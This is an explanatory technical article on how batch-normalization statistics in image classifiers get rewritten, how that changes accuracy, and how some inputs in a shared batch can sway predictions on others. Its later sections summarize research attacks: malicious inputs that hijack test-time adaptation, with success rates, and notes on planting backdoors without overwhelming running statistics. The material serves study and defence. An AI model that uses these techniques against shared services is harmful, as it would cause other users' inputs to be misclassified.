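# Normalization statistics as a way to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights

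## What are normalization statistics, and how do they get rewritten?

Normalization statistics are averages of a neural network's internal signals. Many image classifiers store thousands of these averages next to their trained weights and use them in every prediction. The software measures them from whatever data passes through the network, instead of setting them by gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. Someone can therefore change the model's behaviour by replacing the statistics, on purpose or by accident, without changing any trained weight.

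If stored averages can change what a model does, an attacker might be able to use them to plant a backdoor, and a defender might be able to use them to find or remove one, without changing any weights. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. For example, a classifier might read road signs correctly until a small yellow square appears on one, and then output a label that an attacker chose. The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants.

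### Channels, batches and the formula

An image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers. A typical layer applies a set of small filters, each of which produces a grid of numbers. The numbers are large where the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, occurs in the picture. Each grid is called a *channel*, and the numbers in it are called *activations*. Computers process pictures in groups, called *batches*, for speed.

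Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, describe the resulting block of numbers by four axes: the picture's place in the batch, the channel, the height and the width. *Batch normalization* takes one channel at a time and pools its activations over the other three axes. With 32 pictures and a grid of 7 by 7 positions, that makes 1,568 numbers per channel, from which the layer computes one mean and one variance. (Most language models use layer normalization or RMS normalization instead, which work within a single input and store no averages.)

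*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. Every change to a network's early layers alters the range of numbers that the later layers receive, so the later layers must keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed holding the mean and variance of those numbers steady, and their image classifier matched the original model's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Researchers have since offered other explanations of why the method works so well. By 2021 nearly all leading convolutional image networks included it, according to *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021).

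For an activation h in some channel, the layer outputs

y = γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the channel's mean and σ² its variance. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the square root of the variance gives the activations mean 0 and variance 1. The constant ε prevents division by zero; PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* sets it to 0.00001 by default. The *affine parameters* are γ, which scales the result, and β, which shifts it. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because forcing every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 could limit what the layer can represent. With suitable values of γ and β, the network can recover the original activations if those work best.

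Gradient descent trains γ and β, one pair for each channel, starting from 1 and 0. It doesn't train μ and σ², which come only from measurement. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, registers γ and β as parameters and the stored mean and variance as "buffers", which PyTorch's *Buffer* describes as data that "should not be considered a model parameter". Buffers are still part of the model's state, and PyTorch saves them by default. A *checkpoint*, the file in which a developer releases a model, therefore normally contains both the trained weights and a set of measured averages, its *shipped statistics*.

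Wu and Johnson stress that gradient descent neither uses nor updates these averages, but they argue that computing them is still a form of training, with a different algorithm. That seems right, because the averages depend on data just as weights do, and unsuitable data can spoil them. The process needs no labels, however, and very little compute.

### Training mode and evaluation mode

A batch-normalization layer has two modes. In *training mode*, it takes μ and σ² from the current batch (the *batch statistics*) and also uses them to update stored averages (the *running statistics*). In *evaluation mode*, which is meant for predictions, it uses the running statistics as μ and σ² and doesn't update them.

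Training uses the mean of each batch instead of the stored values because it has to take account of how the mean depends on the weights, which is practical for one batch but not for a whole dataset. Ioffe and Szegedy give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a layer adds a trained number b to its input and then subtracts the mean of the result. If gradient descent treats that mean as a constant, it may raise b to lower the error. The subtraction cancels the increase exactly, so the error doesn't change and gradient descent keeps raising b without end. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up in this way in their first experiments.

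In training mode, the output for one picture depends on the other pictures in its batch. A user who submits a photograph wants the answer to depend only on that photograph, so the model uses fixed statistics when making predictions.

They also reduce the formula to something very simple. Once μ and σ² are constants, the layer multiplies each activation by one number and adds another:

y = a·h + c, where a = γ/√(σ² + ε) and c = β − aμ

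*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form and notes that it can be folded into the previous layer's weights. Replacing a measured average can change behaviour because the arithmetic at prediction time does not depend on which numbers were measured and which were trained. Raising the stored mean by some amount has the same effect as lowering the trained shift β by a times that amount. Changing the stored variance rescales the channel, as changing γ would, and also moves the offset.

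In a channel with γ = 1, β = 0 and a stored variance of 1, an activation of 5 comes out as 5 if the stored mean is 0, and as 0 if the stored mean is 5 (ignoring ε). Many networks next apply ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. In those networks, a stored mean of 5 would make all activations below 5 in that channel become zero before the next layer. Editing the statistics can turn existing channels up, down or off, but within a layer it cannot create a new filter or blend one channel into another.

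### How the running average moves

After each batch in training mode, PyTorch updates the stored mean by the rule

new stored mean = (1 − m) × old stored mean + m × batch mean

where m, the *momentum*, is 0.1 by default. The variance follows the same rule. A new layer starts with a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1.

Suppose the stored mean is 0 and someone runs batches through the network whose mean in this channel is 5. After the first pass the stored mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. After the second it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95. After n passes it is 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which gives about 2.6 for n = 7, about 4.5 for n = 22, and a value within one per cent of 5 for n = 44. These passes change no weights and use no labels.

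In training mode, every layer normalizes with the batch statistics, so changes to the stored values don't affect the activations that deeper layers receive. As long as the weights stay fixed and similar data keep arriving, the target therefore stays at 5, as the example assumes, and the stored mean approaches it.

The speed depends on m, which is easy to set wrongly because libraries define "momentum" differently. In Keras, another popular library, the documentation for the *BatchNormalization layer* defines it as the weight on the *old* value, with a default of 0.99, which is equivalent to 0.01 in PyTorch. With that default, the same 22 batches would bring the stored mean only to about 1.0, and reaching 4.5 would take roughly 230. Confusing the two conventions in the other direction is worse. In a PyTorch forum discussion, *Resnet101 sensitive to previous evaluations in train mode?*, a user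 mentions typically setting momentum to 0.9, which under PyTorch's rule would move the stored mean from 0 to 4.5 in a single batch.

Even with a sensible m, the running average is a rough estimate because, while the weights are still changing, it mixes measurements from the current network with measurements from earlier versions. Wu and Johnson tracked one channel of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and found that early in training its stored mean was often outside the range of current batch means. They recommend a procedure they call PreciseBN, which holds the weights fixed, runs many batches, and averages their statistics equally. Between 1,000 and 10,000 images were enough for stable accuracy, and they estimate that doing this after every pass through the training data would add about 0.5% to the computation needed for training. Any such recomputation with the weights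 fixed is a *refit*, or recalibration.

### Ordinary operations that rewrite the statistics

The simplest way to rewrite the statistics is to forget to switch the model from training mode to evaluation mode before running it. The user in the forum discussion loaded a pretrained ResNet-101, ran it in evaluation mode on one photograph and got an output of 13.77. The user then ran the same photograph once in training mode, without updating any weights, and returned to evaluation mode, where the output was now 13.30. One photograph is enough to change the statistics because each channel still contains many positions to average over.

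Switching off gradients does not stop the running statistics from changing. In *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation*, another forum discussion, a user reasons that a model whose parameters cannot change must keep its running statistics too. The reply explains that the statistics are buffers, which need no gradients and still change in training mode. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes evaluation mode as entirely separate from the settings that disable gradients, and says the programmer is responsible for choosing it, for instance to keep validation data from altering the running statistics. PyTorch's *inference_mode* page also warns that the setting does not put the model into evaluation mode.

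The same gap affects fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. A common recipe "freezes" all layers but the last. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends freezing parameters by turning off their gradients, but the buffers can still change. In *Is it necessary to set BatchNorm to eval mode*, a forum user notices that PyTorch's tutorial does this with a ResNet-18 and then sets the whole model to training mode. The reply confirms that the running statistics of the frozen layers keep changing, and suggests that this might even help if the new data differ from the old. The frozen layers then compute different features than they did before fine-tuning, even though their weights are the same. In Keras, marking a batch-normalization layer as untrainable also makes it use its stored statistics, so "we froze the backbone" can describe different experiments in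 the two libraries.

Other rewrites are deliberate. Weight averaging combines the weights of several moments in training into one network, often a more accurate one. That combined network never processed a batch during training, so nobody has measured its activations. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* supplies a function for the purpose, `update_bn`, and its steps show what a refit amounts to. The function

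- resets every stored mean to 0 and every stored variance to 1;
- switches the model to training mode and replaces the exponential average by a plain one, in which all batches count equally;
- makes one pass over a dataset, with gradients off;
- restores the earlier settings.

The caller supplies the dataset, and the function checks nothing about its content. Whoever picks the data picks the statistics.

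Pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, creates a similar need. Removing channels changes the inputs to later layers, so the old averages no longer fit. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) describes refitting the statistics as widely used after pruning and also after quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision and slightly shifts its activations through rounding. The amount of data used varies. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned detectors for attacks on internet-connected devices, refits with 200 batches of 4,096 training records each, or about 819,000 records, without labels or weight updates. It also measures how far each stored mean was from its refitted value, in units of the refitted standard deviation. This unit accounts for each channel's spread, since a shift of 5 is small in a channel whose activations range over hundreds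 but large in one where they range over two or three.

*Test-time adaptation* methods update a deployed model from the unlabelled inputs it receives, often by recomputing its normalization statistics. The data used for the update are therefore chosen by whoever sends the inputs, and no longer by the developer. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that learned from clear daylight scenes and then meets snow or fog. The paper surveys the continual version, in which conditions keep changing and nobody resets the model between them, so changes caused by one batch of inputs carry over to the next.

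In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, each train a copy of a model on private data, and a central server merges the copies. The standard procedure, federated averaging, takes a weighted average of everything in the copies, including their running statistics. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the implementations in FedML, a federated learning library, do this, and it does the same. But *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the averages of the clients' statistics generally differ from the merged model's statistics.

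Averaging the clients' statistics can give the wrong values for two reasons. The first is that each client measured its statistics on its own copy of the model, whose weights had already moved away from the others. The second is that averaging the variances leaves out the difference between the clients' means. Suppose two clients have equally large datasets, and in one channel their means are 0 and 10 and both variances are 1. Averaging gives a mean of 5, which is right for the pooled data, and a variance of 1, when the pooled variance is 26. An activation of 10 is then normalized to 5 when it should be about 1. Chen and colleagues correct both faults by having each client measure its statistics on the shared model before it starts training, and having the server add the spread between the clients' means to the variance.

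### Lasting changes and momentary effects

All these operations can make lasting changes to the model. Batch statistics can also change a prediction without changing the model. These two effects are easy to confuse because training mode produces both at once. PyTorch's code separates the cases as follows.

| Setting of the layer | Statistics behind the current prediction | Stored statistics afterwards |
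|---|---|---|
| Evaluation mode | running statistics | same as before |
| Training mode | batch statistics | closer to the batch |
| Either mode, in a layer built to keep no running statistics | batch statistics | none exist |

A momentary effect lasts for one batch. If a picture of a cat shares its batch with 31 pictures of static, the batch statistics shift and the classifier may mislabel the cat. If the layer stores no statistics, the next batch is unaffected. Wu and Johnson argue that using batch statistics at prediction time is often illegitimate because the model "no longer makes independent predictions for each sample". They allow an exception for object detectors that examine hundreds of regions within one image, because the whole batch comes from a single input.

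If unusual data shifts a stored mean, the shift affects every later prediction, for every user, until someone restores the old values or refits them. Some forms of test-time adaptation carry an updated average forward in this way, while others normalize each incoming batch by its own statistics and store nothing, so knowing that a system uses test-time adaptation is not enough to tell whether the effect lasts. One way to check is to run the same picture in evaluation mode before and after the suspect data. If the weights are unchanged and there is no other source of randomness, a different output means that the stored statistics have moved. Comparing only the model's parameters before and after would miss the change, because PyTorch does not count the statistics as parameters.

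## How much does a classifier change when only its stored statistics change?

When the trained weights stay the same, the size of the change depends on which pictures the new statistics come from. Recomputing the statistics on thousands of ordinary, varied pictures can lower accuracy by as little as half a percentage point. Using statistics from a single class can make a ten-class model do worse than random guessing.

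### Normalizing each picture with its own class's averages

The most extreme result comes from 2026, when Saffarini, in *Testing the "Benign Running Statistics" Hypothesis*, swapped the running statistics of trained classifiers and counted how often they still chose the right label. Each picture went through the same network under three conditions:

- with *global* statistics, which cover all classes, as in normal use;
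- with *same-class* statistics, so that the network normalizes a photograph of a cat with the averages for cats;
- with *wrong-class* statistics, so that it normalizes the cat with, say, the averages for trucks.

The experiment made 1,320 paired comparisons using 22 trained models from four architectures and three datasets. The main results come from a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It still classified 65.4% of the pictures correctly with wrong-class statistics, but only 3.5% with same-class statistics, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

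In a follow-up, Saffarini replaced only the means or only the variances.

| Statistics in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| global | about 90% |
| wrong-class mean and variance | 65.4% |
| same-class mean, global variance | 76.7% |
| global mean, same-class variance | 27.2% |
| same-class mean and variance | 3.5% (2.8% in the follow-up) |

The 90% is an inference from two other figures: replacing the statistics in every layer cost 86.8 points and left 2.8%.

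Saffarini tested the common view that running statistics are a harmless approximation, and that replacing them hurts in the same way as any other mismatch between training data and new data. On that view, same-class statistics should do no more damage than wrong-class ones, because Saffarini takes them to be closer to the global values. The comparison is cleaner than that if the classes are equally large and the wrong class varies evenly, because both conditions then use the same ten sets of statistics equally often. They differ only in which picture is paired with which set, so the 62-point gap can't come from one condition using more unusual statistics than the other.

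The p-value below 10⁻¹⁹ in the paper's title comes from ten paired runs comparing same-class with global statistics, and the results varied little from run to run. This is ample reason to reject the harmless-approximation view, but it doesn't show which explanation should replace it.

The experiment is a diagnostic that measures how much a classifier relies on the difference between a picture's activations and the stored averages. Nobody could use it directly as an attack, because choosing the same-class statistics requires knowing each picture's correct label and changing the model between pictures. An attacker with that much access could change the answer itself. However, a long run of pictures from one class can produce the same statistics by accident, and the experiment's results also apply to that case.

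### Why same-class averages remove the evidence

A one-layer version of the network gives most of the intuition. Suppose a linear classifier directly follows the normalization layer, and ignore the variance for now. Let h be the picture's activations, one number per channel, μ the stored means, and w_k the weights with which the classifier scores class k. The score is w_k·(h − μ), where the dot means multiplying channel by channel and adding up. For an average picture of class c, h equals the class mean μ_c, and the score for the correct class is

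w_c·(μ_c − μ)

Training has made this large when μ is the global mean. Saffarini's closing argument is that putting the same-class mean in its place gives exactly zero:

w_c·(μ_c − μ_c) = 0

The scores for all the other classes become zero too, so an average cat now provides no evidence for any label.

To see what wrong-class means do, take three channels that respond to cats, dogs and trucks. An average cat produces activations (3, 0, 0), an average dog (0, 3, 0) and an average truck (0, 0, 3). The classifier scores each class by its own channel. An average cat then gets these scores:

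| Means subtracted | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| global (1, 1, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| cat (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog (0, 3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |

With the dog means, the cat still wins, and its lead over the dog doubles from 3 to 6. The algebra therefore explains the direction of Saffarini's result, but it gets the amounts wrong. It implies that wrong-class statistics should do no harm, but they lowered accuracy by about 25 points. It also implies that same-class statistics should reduce the network to guessing, but they took accuracy well below that level.

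The one-layer argument also doesn't account for the effect of the variances. In a single layer, dividing a channel by a different positive number weakens or strengthens the evidence but can't cancel it. Yet replacing only the variances caused a drop of about 62 points, compared with 13 for replacing only the means. Saffarini reports this result as contrary to the argument.

One possible explanation is that the channels that respond to cats also vary most across photographs of cats, while staying near zero across photographs of trucks. The same-class variance would then be large in the channels that carry the evidence and small in the rest, so normalizing with it would weaken the evidence and amplify the noise. Even if halving the evidence once didn't change the answer, halving it in ten successive layers would leave about a thousandth of it. Wrong-class variances would leave the cat channels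 mostly intact, which would fit the gap between the two conditions. Comparing each channel's variance across classes would test this conjecture.

Saffarini has evidence that depth matters. Replacing the statistics in one layer at a time lowered accuracy by a total of 29.4 points when the separate drops were added together. Replacing them in all layers at once lowered it by 86.8 points, 2.95 times as much, and the ratio was similar across three training runs with different random starts. Saffarini was testing whether errors multiply from layer to layer. I would expect a similar pattern even if they only added up, because accuracy doesn't change until a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

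Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points, and replacing the statistics in each of ten layers reduces that lead by 1 point. Any one replacement then leaves accuracy unchanged, but all ten together make the classifier's answer wrong. Measuring the scores instead of the accuracy would distinguish the two possibilities.

### How much the controls rule out

Saffarini ran three further tests against rival explanations, but the results of two were almost certain in advance. In one, the substitution had no effect on networks with group normalization, which takes its statistics from groups of channels within each picture and stores none that could be replaced. The other used temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number. This made the model less confident but couldn't change its accuracy, because the same class always scores highest. The scaling did cut the expected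 calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.394 to 0.151, so the network was overconfident as well as wrong.

The third test used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features to find out what information they contain. The probe was at least 99.7% accurate on the network's features after the substitution. Saffarini concludes that the substitution did not stop the network from extracting the right features.

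In the same-class condition, each picture's label determines which statistics the network applies to it, so the features depend on the label as well as the picture. The probe may therefore be decoding which statistics were substituted. Suppose a blank patch produces an activation of 0 in a channel whose mean is 1 for cats and 3 for dogs, with a variance of 1 for both. Global statistics would give the patch the same value in every picture. Same-class statistics would turn it into −1 in a cat picture and −3 in a dog picture, so a probe could tell the two apart from the blank patch alone.

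The probe's 99.7% accuracy is suspicious. The intact network gets about 90% right, and a linear probe on its features would normally do about as well, so a score ten points higher suggests that the labels have leaked, although the probe could also score this high if its test pictures came from the network's own training data. One could test for leakage by giving every picture a random label, normalizing it with that class's statistics, and training a probe to recover the random label. With ten classes, accuracy clearly above 10% would mean the labels had leaked.

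The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the probe. It is uncertain whether the damaged network still holds the information it needs to classify the pictures.

### Refits on too few pictures

An ordinary refit uses no labels, but it can be inaccurate if it uses too little data. The mean of n independent measurements with standard deviation σ typically misses the true mean by about σ/√n. The typical error is about a quarter of σ with 16 measurements and an eighth with 64, so halving it takes four times the data.

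Counting the measurements is less simple, because neighbouring positions in a picture tend to have similar activations. For the earlier batch of 32 pictures with a 7 by 7 grid, the error would be about 0.025σ if all 1,568 numbers per channel were independent, and about 0.18σ if all the positions in a picture were identical, leaving only 32 independent numbers. The actual error is somewhere between these values. Early layers have larger grids than late ones, so a small batch usually gives more accurate estimates of their statistics.

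In the extreme case, when a batch holds one picture and the grid has a single position, the mean equals the activation, so subtracting it leaves zero whatever the picture shows. This is the same cancellation as in Saffarini's algebra, with a class of one member.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) normalized each test batch with its own statistics, without changing the weights. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Averaged over six corruptions, accuracy rose from 68.51% with the stored statistics to 82.27% with statistics from batches of 32. Larger batches raised it only slightly further, to 83.35% for 128 and 83.62% for 512.

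Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 raised accuracy by 1.08 points, and increasing it from 128 to 512 raised it by 0.27, a quarter as much. This is consistent with a loss of accuracy proportional to the square of the sampling error, σ²/n, though three batch sizes are too few to establish a rule. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model trained on photographs, with accuracy of 58.49% for batches of 16 and 59.87% for batches of 128, using batch statistics together with mirrored copies of each picture.

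Error rates are much higher with very small batches. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) compares adaptation methods at several batch sizes. One method, RMT, mislabelled 16.7% of CIFAR-10-C pictures with batches of 64 and 51.4% with batches of 4. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to a thousand-class dataset, RMT and two other methods had error rates above 97% with batches of 4. These methods also update weights, so bad statistics may not be the only cause of the errors.

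One remedy is to mix the batch statistics with the stored ones. *SPeaR* (2026), which presents another adaptation method, tests five mixtures, in steps of 25%, at batch sizes from 4 to 256. An even mixture gave the lowest error at every size on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The best mixture didn't measurably shift towards the batch statistics as the batch grew, as it should have if sampling error were their only drawback. The steps were too coarse to rule out a small shift, but the stored statistics seem to contribute something that a larger batch doesn't replace.

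### Refits on a single class

More data doesn't help if all of it comes from one class. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that when examples of one class arrive in a long run, the statistics of even a large batch reflect that class instead of the change in conditions that the refit was supposed to correct. A wildlife camera that films the same herd all afternoon would produce such a run.

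*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) gives a small example. A single activation averages −2 in one class and +2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the classifier uses its sign to choose the class. When the classes are equally common, the overall mean is 0 and the classifier gets about 2% of pictures wrong. If seven-eighths of the new pictures belong to the negative class, the overall mean becomes −1.5. Refitting the statistics to these pictures moves the overall mean back to 0, which shifts the negative class's mean from −2 to −0.5. The classifier then gets about 31% of that class wrong, whereas without the refit it would still have got only about 2% wrong.

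If the negative class makes up a share p of the data, the refit moves its centre to −4(1 − p). When p = 1, as in Saffarini's same-class condition, the centre is at 0 and the classifier performs at chance. The centre moves gradually as p changes, so no threshold separates a balanced refit from one that ruins the classifier.

Burns and Steinhardt then refitted a real classifier's normalization statistics on CIFAR-10-C pictures from fewer and fewer classes, and tested it on those classes. Accuracy fell steadily, dropping below 50% with a single class, which is still far above Saffarini's 3.5%. However, the networks were different, and the single-class result covers only the first class on the list, which may not be typical.

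Most of the accuracy loss came from the deep layers. The network had 37 batch-normalization layers, and when Burns and Steinhardt kept the old statistics in the last 16, accuracy stayed high even when the new statistics came from a single class. Keeping the old statistics in the first layers instead didn't help. Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, while late layers respond to features of particular classes. Averages over one class are therefore close to the usual values in the early layers but far from them in the late layers.

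Developers can change a model's stored statistics by accident. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if its training had never included certain data, called the *forget set*. When the forget set is a whole class, every batch drawn from it contains only that class. *PURGE* (Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) reports that when batch-normalization layers were left in training mode during such a procedure, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapsed to 21.6% within a few hundred steps. The paper attributes the collapse to the single-class batches overwriting the running statistics. Switching the layers to evaluation mode fixed it at once.

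It is less clear that the statistics did all the damage. Averages from one class are same-class statistics for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and wrong-class statistics for the rest. At Saffarini's accuracies of 3.5% and 65.4%, that would leave about 59% overall, far more than 21.6%. Jawandhia and colleagues used a different network, which may have been more sensitive, but they were also training the weights. Evaluation mode protects the stored averages and also changes the activations on which the weights train, so the fix doesn't separate the two causes. Refitting the collapsed model on pictures from all ten classes would have done so. (The same question matters for judging whether an unlearned model has really forgotten anything.)

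In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained backdoors into image classifiers by adding pictures with a trigger, all labelled "hen". They warn that a batch of identically labelled inputs can overwhelm the running statistics, so they recommend altering only a fraction of each batch.

### Refits on corrupted or attacked pictures

Refits became popular because they often help when conditions change. In Burns and Steinhardt's tests, a refit on the corrupted pictures raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 38.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha report a larger gain on strong impulse noise, the hardest of their 75 combinations of corruption and severity, where switching to batch statistics, with no other change, raised accuracy from 27.08% to 63.73%.

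Refitting tends to lower accuracy slightly when nothing needs correcting. Batch statistics lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the original model already handled well. Burns and Steinhardt found that refitting on clean test pictures lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet. They attribute this to the random cropping and flipping of pictures during training, which the original averages reflect and the refitted ones don't. Applying the same cropping and flipping during the refit prevented the loss.

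Refitting the normalization statistics can lower accuracy when only part of the picture has changed. Burns and Steinhardt painted a black border over three-quarters of each picture's area. The original CIFAR-10 model got 65.0% of these pictures right, and refitting the statistics reduced this to 52.5%. The border pulls each channel's mean and variance away from their usual values, and correcting for that distorts the activations in the centre, where the object is.

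Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tested refits on pictures altered by adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture's pixels, calculated to cause a wrong answer. They hypothesized that these changes also shift the activations, so that the stored averages no longer fit. They normalized each batch of 128 attacked pictures with the batch's own statistics, without retraining. Accuracy under one iterative attack rose from 7.7% to 69.3% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 23.1% to 46.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 4.0% to 18.0% on ImageNet.

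Awais and colleagues regard this gain as proof of their hypothesis, but it could also come from a mismatch between the attack and the network. Changing the statistics changes the function that the network computes, so pixel changes calculated against the stored statistics may be less effective when the network uses different ones. Ruling this out would require recalculating the attack against the network with batch statistics.

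Their own comparison with other kinds of network gives this doubt some support. A network with layer normalization, which has no stored averages to go out of date, got 30.1% right under the same attack on CIFAR-10, more than the 23.1% with stored statistics but well short of 46.7%. Outdated averages may therefore explain only part of the gain, although networks with different normalization also differ in other ways.

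The method has obvious drawbacks as a defence. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 92.1% to 87.2%, and with small batches accuracy dropped to zero. The method also relies on every picture in the batch having undergone the same attack, but an attacker who shares a batch with other users can choose inputs that shift the statistics against those users.

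## Can some inputs in a batch change the predictions on others?

Yes, if the deployed model normalizes with batch statistics, which link each prediction to the other inputs in the batch.

The link matters most for test-time adaptation, because most of its methods use batch statistics and a shared service may process pictures from several users together. Since 2023, researchers have exploited the link to make models mislabel pictures that nobody had altered. Some of these attacks succeed almost every time, but the attacks vary widely in how much knowledge and control they require, and the researchers disagree about how much an attacker could realistically have.

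### How far a few inputs can move the statistics

Take one channel with mean μ and variance σ² across a batch of ordinary pictures. Now suppose that in a fraction p of the pictures the activations are higher by δ, and that these pictures are otherwise like the rest. The statistics become

new mean = μ + pδ

new variance = σ² + p(1 − p)δ²

The extra variance comes from the distance between the two groups. A federated server leaves out this same quantity when it averages its clients' variances.

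Suppose someone shifts 10 inputs in a batch of 200 by ten standard deviations. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean rises to 0.5 and the variance to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75, which is a standard deviation of about 2.4. An innocent picture with an activation of 1.0 would normally keep that value. Now the layer turns it into (1.0 − 0.5)/2.4, or about 0.21 (before the affine parameters, and ignoring ε). The same calculation for other numbers of shifted inputs gives:

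| Shifted inputs out of 200 | Batch mean | Batch variance | Innocent activation of 0 becomes | Innocent activation of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.50 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.75 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 17 | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 5 | 26 | −0.98 | −0.78 |

The activations of the unshifted inputs all move down, and the differences between them shrink. With 10 shifted inputs, the gap between activations of 0 and 1 falls to 0.42. A larger δ would narrow the gap further, towards zero, but however large δ is, an unshifted activation of 0 can't fall below −√(p/(1 − p)), which is −0.23 when 5% of the batch is shifted and −1 when half is. So a few extreme inputs can erase most of the information a channel carries about the other pictures, but moving their activations a long way in one direction takes a large share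 of the batch.

This arithmetic covers one channel. A real network has thousands, and each layer passes its distorted output to the next, so an attack may not need to shift any single channel by ten standard deviations.

### Guessing the missing class

Hajaj and Gillies (2018) found in *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* that the effect can appear without an attacker. They trained classifiers on *balanced batches*, each of which contained exactly one picture from every class. A balanced CIFAR-10 batch has ten pictures, one of a cat, one of a truck and so on.

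Training on balanced batches made almost no difference when the network was tested in the usual way, one picture at a time with fixed statistics. A 44-layer model mislabelled 3.90% of the test pictures, against 3.89% after normal training. When the test pictures were also arranged in balanced batches and the network used batch statistics, the error fell to 0.69%.

To find out why, they took a balanced batch of ten pictures that the network classified with high confidence, and replaced them one at a time with a picture that it normally got wrong. Each time, the network gave the new picture the label of the class now missing from the batch. A picture that the network classified with high confidence kept its own label whichever picture it replaced. When they inserted two pictures that the network normally got wrong, it gave them only the two missing labels, though sometimes the same one to both.

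Subtracting the batch mean is enough for some inputs to change the predictions on others in the earlier toy network, whose three channels respond to cats, dogs and trucks. Suppose a batch contains a clear dog (0, 3, 0), a clear truck (0, 0, 3) and a blurred picture with activations (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The batch means are about (0.07, 1.07, 1.07). After subtraction, the blurred picture scores 0.13 for cat and −0.87 for dog and truck, so the network classifies it as a cat, although its original activations were equal. If a second clear dog replaces the blurred picture, the means are (0, 2, 1) and each dog scores (0, 1, −1). The network still classifies both as dogs, but "dog" leads the next class by only 1 point, compared with 3 in a balanced batch.

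Hajaj and Gillies attribute their effect to training, from which the network could learn that every class occurs once per batch. The toy network showed the effect without such training, so part of theirs may come from the arithmetic of normalization alone. Testing a normally trained network on balanced batches would have separated the two explanations, but they don't report that test.

As they point out, nobody could use this to improve a classifier, because balancing the test batches requires the labels that the classifier is supposed to predict. The benefit also shrinks as the number of classes grows. Balanced batches removed 81% of the errors on a set of 10 ImageNet classes, 54% on a set of 50 and 33% on a set of 100. For security, the relevant findings are that the rest of the batch changed a picture's predicted label only where the network was unsure, and that the other pictures in the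 batch were ordinary photographs.

### Attacks that end with the batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to use the link for an attack. In their *targeted* version, the attacker picks another user's picture and tries to make the model give it a specific wrong label. The attacker does not alter that picture and controls only a few others in its batch.

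Wu and colleagues assume the attacker can access the model's current weights and read every other picture in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker has no training data, however, and in most of the experiments doesn't know which adaptation method the victim uses.

The experiments covered six adaptation methods on batches of 200 images, using a 26-layer network for the two CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer network for ImageNet-C. The table lists the attack success rate for each method, from the most resistant to the least.

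| Malicious inputs out of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 58–81% |
| 10 | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 20 | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 | 83–93% | 99.9–100% | not reported |

Even the lowest figure is a large effect. Without an attack, the model misclassified about 10.7% of the CIFAR-10-C images. If those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, each would come up about 1.2% of the time.

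The simplest of the six methods replaces the stored statistics with those of the batch and changes nothing else. The attack's success rate against it was the highest or joint-highest in every cell. Batch statistics alone are therefore enough for the attack to work. The other methods' weight updates gave only partial protection, which disappeared as the number of malicious inputs grew.

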